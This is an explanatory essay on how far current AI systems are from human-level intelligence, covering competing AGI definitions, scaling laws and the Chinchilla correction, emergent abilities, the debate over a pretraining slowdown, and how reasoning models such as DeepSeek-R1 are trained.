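# How far current AI systems are from human-level intelligence, and whether scaling alone can close the gap

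## What "human-level" and "scaling alone" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system that can match humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or checking spelling. The systems closest to AGI are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Developers have improved these systems largely by spending more on bigger networks, more text and more computation. Researchers and investors disagree about how far the systems still are from human-level intelligence and whether more of the same spending would close the gap.

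*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel made it the title of a book. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. We can't say how far current systems are from human-level intelligence until both are specified, along with how reliably the machine must perform.

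### Which people, which tasks, how reliably

Most adults would score close to zero at translating Turkish into English, while professional translators do it all day. A program could therefore translate the same page far better than the average adult but still worse than a professional.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, choose the broad comparison. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of them the system beats. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English prose against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, Todd defends the skilled comparison by pointing out that employers don't fill most jobs with randomly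 selected people. Some forecasters set a higher bar and compare systems with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Even within a fixed group of people, ability depends on the tools they use. A commenter under Todd's essay objected that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues don't settle which tools to allow, but suggest choosing them according to the purpose of the comparison. Someone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the real alternative.

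Most definitions do not require physical tasks. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They do require metacognition, such as the ability to learn a new skill or to know when to ask for help. Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties, including social cognition, and expect a system that falls below the human median in even one to struggle in some real situations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, proposed five practical tests instead: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. The cooking test requires a robot, but according to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Marcus would accept any three of the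 five from a single system, so a system could pass without a body.

Marcus also asks for reliability comparable to a human's, and many impressive demonstrations fall short of that standard. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, makes independent errors and never catches them will finish a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Its best run might still be flawless, so whether it "can do" the task depends on whether one counts the best run or the typical one.

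People may also get less out of a system than it is capable of. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as better than most people at drawing, but thought it might perform a level lower in practice because few users could write the instructions that produced its best work.

### Two definitions and one system

The Levels of AGI framework rates a system by how well it performs and how many kinds of task it covers. Performance has five levels above "no AI". The ratings below date from September 2023.

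| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | none |
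| 5 Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure) | none |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that it will be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the framework for treating breadth as a choice between "narrow" and "general", which they would replace with five levels of breadth.

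OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on jobs rather than faculties and percentiles. Pay is measurable, which is an advantage, but the definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for directly and does not say what counts as "most". Read literally, it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, given that the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They place OpenAI's threshold at Exceptional AGI (the 99th percentile), two levels above the Competent AGI (the 50th percentile) that they think fits most other definitions.

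GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, shows how much these definitions matter. Business Standard reports its scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole multi-step workflows. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees and remembers. The higher score comes from a harness that lets Astra keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

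Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas defines AGI by generality alone, and by that measure the barely articulate early language models already qualified.

On the Levels framework, Astra is at least Emerging, and it must rank much higher in some narrow fields. These scores can't show whether it is Competent overall, because a success rate is not a percentile. Finishing 41.4% of a set of workflows might be better or much worse than the median office worker would do, and finding out would require testing office workers. Morris and colleagues offer a quicker way to rule a system out, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Human testers solve essentially all of ARC-AGI-3, which counts against Astra if we use its 62.7% score but not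 if we use its 99.9% score, even though the model is the same in both runs. Burnell and colleagues accept this sort of awkwardness as a consequence of testing whole systems, and compare it to deciding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator.

The case is weaker by the charter's definition. Astra works with less supervision than earlier OpenAI models, which fits the "highly autonomous" part. But it failed more than half of the AutomationBench workflows, which is evidence against it outperforming humans at most paid work, unless people fail them too. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, but the launch materials contained no GDPval result for Astra, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless said that he personally thinks "we're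 there".

Whether a system counts as human-level also depends on which humans it is compared with. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a limitation, but matching Goertzel at technical work would be a remarkable result if the comparison were with ordinary adults.

Todd applied the main definitions some months before Astra and concluded that AI systems met none of them. The weaknesses he listed included simple web navigation, projects lasting more than a couple of days, and learning from experience over long periods. OSWorld results suggest that the first may already be out of date. The others are harder to test, so it is harder to show that they have been overcome.

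### How a language model is made and used

An LLM is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for multiplying and adding them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A measure called the loss is high when the token that actually follows was given a low probability. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. A large model trains this way on trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in grammar or geography, but Agüera y Arcas thinks the network has to learn a good deal of both to predict text well.

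Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For example, the model earns a reward when its code passes the tests or when it answers an arithmetic problem correctly.

After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires computation, called inference compute. A developer can use more inference compute by having the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by running the model many times and picking one answer.

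The unit for all this is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of pretraining at 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using it requires no corrections, so the factor falls to 2, and an answer of 10,000 tokens costs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Some 600 million such answers would use as much computation as the pretraining did. (Many recent models activate only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active ones count.)

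Methods also improve, which engineers call algorithmic progress. If a better technique reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what previously took 3 × 10²⁴. Forecasters call the larger figure effective compute. It is a convenient measure, but it combines gains from spending more on computation with gains from better methods.

### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

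"Scaling" can mean three things. In the narrow sense, laboratories pretrain ever larger models on ever more data and change nothing else. In the broad sense, they spend growing budgets on any method already known, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference, but invent no new ones. Many people also use the word for what the industry has actually done, which is to combine larger budgets with new methods.

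*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, sorts experts into camps whose views are closer than their names suggest. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computation to produce AGI by the early 2030s, with incremental algorithmic improvements along the way that they regard as incidental. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that scaling won't be enough, but the more moderate among them expect targeted innovations on top of existing deep learning to produce AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Maximalists and these moderates both foresee bigger models and better methods, and they disagree largely about which of the two will matter more. Maximalists have a much more substantial disagreement with people like Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who believes that LLMs lack the means to model the world and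 plan.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes the scaling hypothesis as the claim that larger models, more data and more computation will approach general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". This definition covers two claims. The narrow one is that greater scale alone is enough, while the broad one allows for refinements and so concerns the progress of the field as a whole. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, so even very good scores from Astra would be weak evidence for the narrow claim. They might support the broad claim if the advances came mostly from using known techniques at larger scale, which outsiders can't easily check.

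"Scaling alone" is also harder to define if AI can do AI research, because a scaled-up model might invent the missing method. Some maximalists are counting on this. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that current systems lack both the capacity for general intelligence and the capacity to invent an architecture that would have it. On that view, human researchers have to make the breakthrough, however large the budget.

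Sarma and colleagues also separate two questions that the phrase "scaling works" combines, whether current progress will continue and whether it leads to general intelligence. This distinction is the most useful part of their review, which offers no new experiments and was mostly drafted by late-2025 language models, with people directing and checking. A shortage of training text bears on the first question, and they cite one estimate that models will use up the stock of good public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Failures on problems unlike anything in the training data bear on the second. Bakshi accepts that performance rises predictably with scale but denies that the rise leads to general intelligence.

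Whether scaling can close the gap also depends on how "human-level" is defined. Someone could reasonably expect broad scaling to produce systems that match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but doubt that it would produce systems that reach the 99th percentile or master the physical work of a kitchen.

Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record would do little to settle the question. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and stay on track through long multi-step tasks. They add that nobody yet knows how to design a test that separates real generalisation from very sophisticated interpolation between known examples.

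## Scaling laws and the GPT models

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of text it trains on and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers fit them to many small training runs, then estimate the loss of a larger one. These laws are the main evidence for scaling in the narrow sense, but they don't predict whether a lower loss brings a model closer to human abilities.

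### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all LLMs. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The team trained them on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then measured each model's loss on text held back from training.

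The loss is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A model with a loss of 2 nats is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² (roughly 7.4) equally likely tokens.

The losses followed power laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes of a graph are logarithmic. When data and computation are plentiful, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. When computation is used optimally, the exponent for computation is −0.050, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

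Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more training text. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared a few months later, fits this advice, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

### The Chinchilla correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that this division of compute between model size and training data was wrong, and that the large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

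1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which one had the lowest loss at each level of computation.
2. They fixed nine computation budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss formed a valley, because a small model has too few parameters to make use of all the text and a large one uses up the budget before it has read enough.
3. They fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs.

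All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the model at each step. Engineers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had come down. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

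Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. This was one comparison between two large models, but the team had predicted the result before training Chinchilla.

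Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a common rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Many developers now go far beyond 20, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run than a larger model of similar ability. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the amount given by the Chinchilla ratio.

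### The formula and a worked example

The third method uses this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the loss from having a finite model, and the third is the loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

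For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, and adding the unrounded terms to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. Suppose a developer has ten times the computation and increases N and D by the same factor. Computation is proportional to N × D, so each grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The predicted loss is then about 1.86.

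In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that DeepMind's published constants fit the data badly. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the points in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula worse. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original ones implied about 70, which was at odds with the model DeepMind had built.

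| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the main results survived sizable errors deliberately introduced into the parameter counts. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that Chinchilla's second method is biased even on perfect synthetic data. For Llama 3, it estimates the cost of the bias at about $1.4 million of unnecessary computation, a small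 amount for a training run of that size.

### The irreducible loss and diminishing returns

The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a writer could usually have continued in several ways. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as an estimate of that loss. With their constants, a perfect predictor's loss is equivalent to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla's is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9.

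The estimate of E, the irreducible loss, depends on the formula used to extrapolate it. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs. The Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of about 0.22, while a rival formula that fitted slightly better gave zero. Kaplan and colleagues instead found that two of their own equations contradicted each other at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Llama 3's largest training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 44 times as much, and models have continued to improve since. The contradiction arose partly because their recipe increased the amount of training text so slowly as compute grew.

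E also doesn't represent human-level performance or a ceiling on intelligence. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, so machines passed humans at this task years ago.

Here, "diminishing returns" means that each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 70% of the previous reduction, according to the original-constants column of the table. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, or tenfold roughly every 20 months. It estimates that effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Because this growth is exponential, a developer can make fairly steady progress despite diminishing returns until money, electricity or text runs short.

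A small drop in average loss can also hide a large gain. Most tokens in a text are easy, such as the second half of a common word, and a model learns them early. The few tokens that depend on following an argument or doing a sum barely affect the average. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point by comparison with an economy, where smooth growth in total output doesn't show which technologies produced it.

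### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 gives the clearest evidence that scale alone improves abilities. OpenAI used nearly the same design for both. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, while GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters and 570 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

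Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in its input, followed by a new case to complete, without changing its parameters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100 this way, against 55 for GPT-2. It could also do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word correctly after seeing it defined once. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did, so scale improved both their knowledge and their ability to pick up a task from examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

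GPT-4, released in 2023, did far better on professional exams than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts it around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. The percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martínez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July. Among qualified attorneys, it scored below the median overall and at the 15th percentile on the written parts.

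OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training method, and it trained the model further with human feedback, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from scale. OpenAI did report that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This strongly supports using the scaling laws to forecast loss.

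### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes don't rise smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores began to climb only at 13 billion parameters. If abilities emerge this way, nobody can forecast them by testing small models. Believers in scaling can therefore hope that the next larger model will gain the missing abilities, though sceptics can reply that this isn't guaranteed.

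Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Scoring only perfect answers as correct therefore makes steady improvement on single digits look like a sudden leap.

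They tested this first by giving GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, and the jumps largely turned into smooth curves. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

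This explains many of the curves well, but the jumps still matter because users often care about the all-or-nothing score. A bank transfer with one wrong digit, for example, goes to the wrong account. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tests stays at chance until pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold, even with smoother measures. The practical dispute is over whether researchers can forecast a useful ability.

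*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how hard it remains to forecast performance on a specific task. It examines a two-step forecast for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first step uses computation to estimate how well a model predicts the text of the correct solutions. The second uses an S-shaped curve to convert that estimate into the share of problems solved. The curve fitted well, but the first step became inaccurate when extrapolated far enough beyond the fitted models, which made the final prediction poor. Models trained further after pretraining followed the trend less cleanly.

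### The pretraining slowdown and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not be reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

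OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. The company reported that it correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 38.2% for the smaller GPT-4o, and scored 36.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 87.3% on the same competition. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

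GPT-4.5 was weaker evidence against scaling than many people took it to be. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, put its pretraining computation at about ten times GPT-4's, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was only a little over half as large as the previous one. The Chinchilla formula predicts a smaller improvement from a smaller increase that starts at a higher level of computation. By then, however, developers could get larger gains on mathematics and code by spending on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead.

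More recent statements from the laboratories are optimistic about pretraining again. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improved pretraining for part of the jump to Gemini 3 in late 2025 and saw "no walls in sight". In 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that a new pretraining run, codenamed Spud, contained about two years of research, according to R&D World. He also said that a better pretrained model is easier to train in the later stages because it makes fewer mistakes while it learns. Both men have products to sell, and both attribute the gains at least partly to better methods, so their statements are weak evidence for scaling alone.

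Open research gives firmer evidence, though at a smaller scale. The Delphi project trained a series of models with one fixed recipe and published its forecasts for the larger ones. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that those forecasts missed the final loss by an average of 0.018 nats on runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, 333 times the largest budget used for fitting. A standard Chinchilla fit to the same small runs missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. Loss still falls predictably at this scale if researchers keep the recipe fixed and choose the formula carefully. But 10²³ FLOP is less than GPT-3 used, so the result doesn't show whether the trend holds for the largest models of 2026.

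Claims that scaling is reaching a limit need the same scrutiny. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training computation and finds that the curve flattens near 95%. But Shukla builds the curve around two models and uses Chinchilla's exponent for parameters as though it were an exponent for computation. Scores on any test with a maximum of 100% also have to flatten eventually, however capable the models become.

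### Marcus's objection and the "Bitter Lesson"

Gary Marcus objects that people treat scaling laws as if they were laws of nature. In a talk that R&D World quotes, he said "They're empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and "Moore's Law ran out". Moore's Law was the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Marcus thinks that scaling has begun to fade in the same way. His examples are Meta's Llama 4, which he says fell short of the scaling curve, and GPT-5, which he found only okay after years of promotion.

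He is right about what kind of laws these are. Kaplan and colleagues themselves compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which works without tracking individual molecules, but admitted that they had no theory from which to derive the formulas. They also wrote that the trends must eventually level off.

An observed regularity can still be a good guide, though. People predicted tides from records long before they could explain them. Moore's Law itself was useful for decades, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar is still growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Marcus's examples are also weak evidence against the scaling laws, because the laws predict pretraining loss and he is judging finished products. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, so even if GPT-5 was disappointing, that is weak evidence of what a much larger pretraining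 run would have achieved.

His objection is stronger for long extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative versions of the Chinchilla formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended each version to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, the versions' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Researchers are still working out what form the formula should take, and better formulas help. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws and cuts the average error on high-compute held-out runs by a factor of 3.9.

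Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, adds that scaling laws are precise only within a given family of models, type of data and training procedure. Frontier developers change all of these between generations, so a law fitted to one generation may not apply to the next, which might do better or worse than the law predicts.

Marcus also claims an unexpected ally in Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that researchers' attempts to build human knowledge into AI systems repeatedly lose to general methods that use more computation. Econlib gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and overtook programs built on human expertise. Advocates of scaling often cite the essay to support building larger language models, but Sutton has since praised Marcus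 for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs".

"The Bitter Lesson" favours general methods of search and learning, but it never claims that predicting human text is the best of them. Sutton has since argued that an intelligent system should learn from its own experience, whereas LLMs get most of their knowledge from what people have already written. His later argument is compatible with the essay, although R&D World presents it as a reversal. Someone can accept the Bitter Lesson and still expect a different method to benefit more from the next thousandfold increase in computation.

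Econlib also describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scaling improves average quality but leaves unpredictable errors. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. If Gans is right, a system could keep improving on average and still lack the reliability that a human-level system needs.

### A claimed proof that learning can't get there

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, makes the much stronger claim that building human-like cognition by learning from data is provably intractable, meaning that the required computation grows far too quickly for any realistic budget. If the proof is correct, the exact exponents of the scaling laws hardly matter.

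Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method she likes. For each situation, there is a set of things a person might do. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks one of those behaviours noticeably more often than chance would. They show that an efficient general method for this task would also efficiently solve a class of problems called NP-hard, which most computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's task is hopeless in general, and that real engineers, with worse data, can't expect to do better.

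Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern of situations and behaviours. Some of those patterns are effectively codes, designed so that their rules are very hard to find. Human behaviour is one pattern, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones.

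Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day, because they don't need a method that finds the perfect route for every possible map. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues also uses almost nothing specific to people, so if it worked without further assumptions about the data, it would seem to rule out learning to recognise cats in photographs, which neural networks do well.

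Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. One is defining "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it is hard. The other is accounting for the inductive biases of actual learning systems, their built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. A transformer doesn't search all possible programs equally, and its biases might suit human language well or badly.

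Van Rooij and colleagues can fairly answer that success on familiar text doesn't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But we can't conclude anything about LLMs from the theorem without a link to human behaviour, and Guerzhoy objects that this link is missing. His reply doesn't settle how much computation and data it would take to learn human-like cognition.

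## Reasoning models and the second way to spend compute

Until September 2024, AI developers bought better performance mainly by pretraining larger models. That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models use extra computation both in reinforcement learning after pretraining and every time they answer a question. Neither use counts as scaling in the narrow sense. AI systems have improved faster since 2024, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from computation and how far it extends beyond mathematics and code.

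### Training a model to reason

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, except that it used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero from an ordinary pretrained model. It gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and the right format. Nobody showed the model examples of good reasoning or graded its individual steps.

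DeepSeek's algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so right attempts score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

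During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers also became much longer, although no rule rewarded length. In a longer answer, the model could check its work and start again if an approach failed.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, in four stages:

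1. It trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rules that rewarded correct answers, the right format and keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the best, mixed them with examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on about 800,000 samples.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of request, and added neural networks that predict which answers people will prefer.

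DeepSeek needed those preference networks because no simple rule can tell whether an essay is good.

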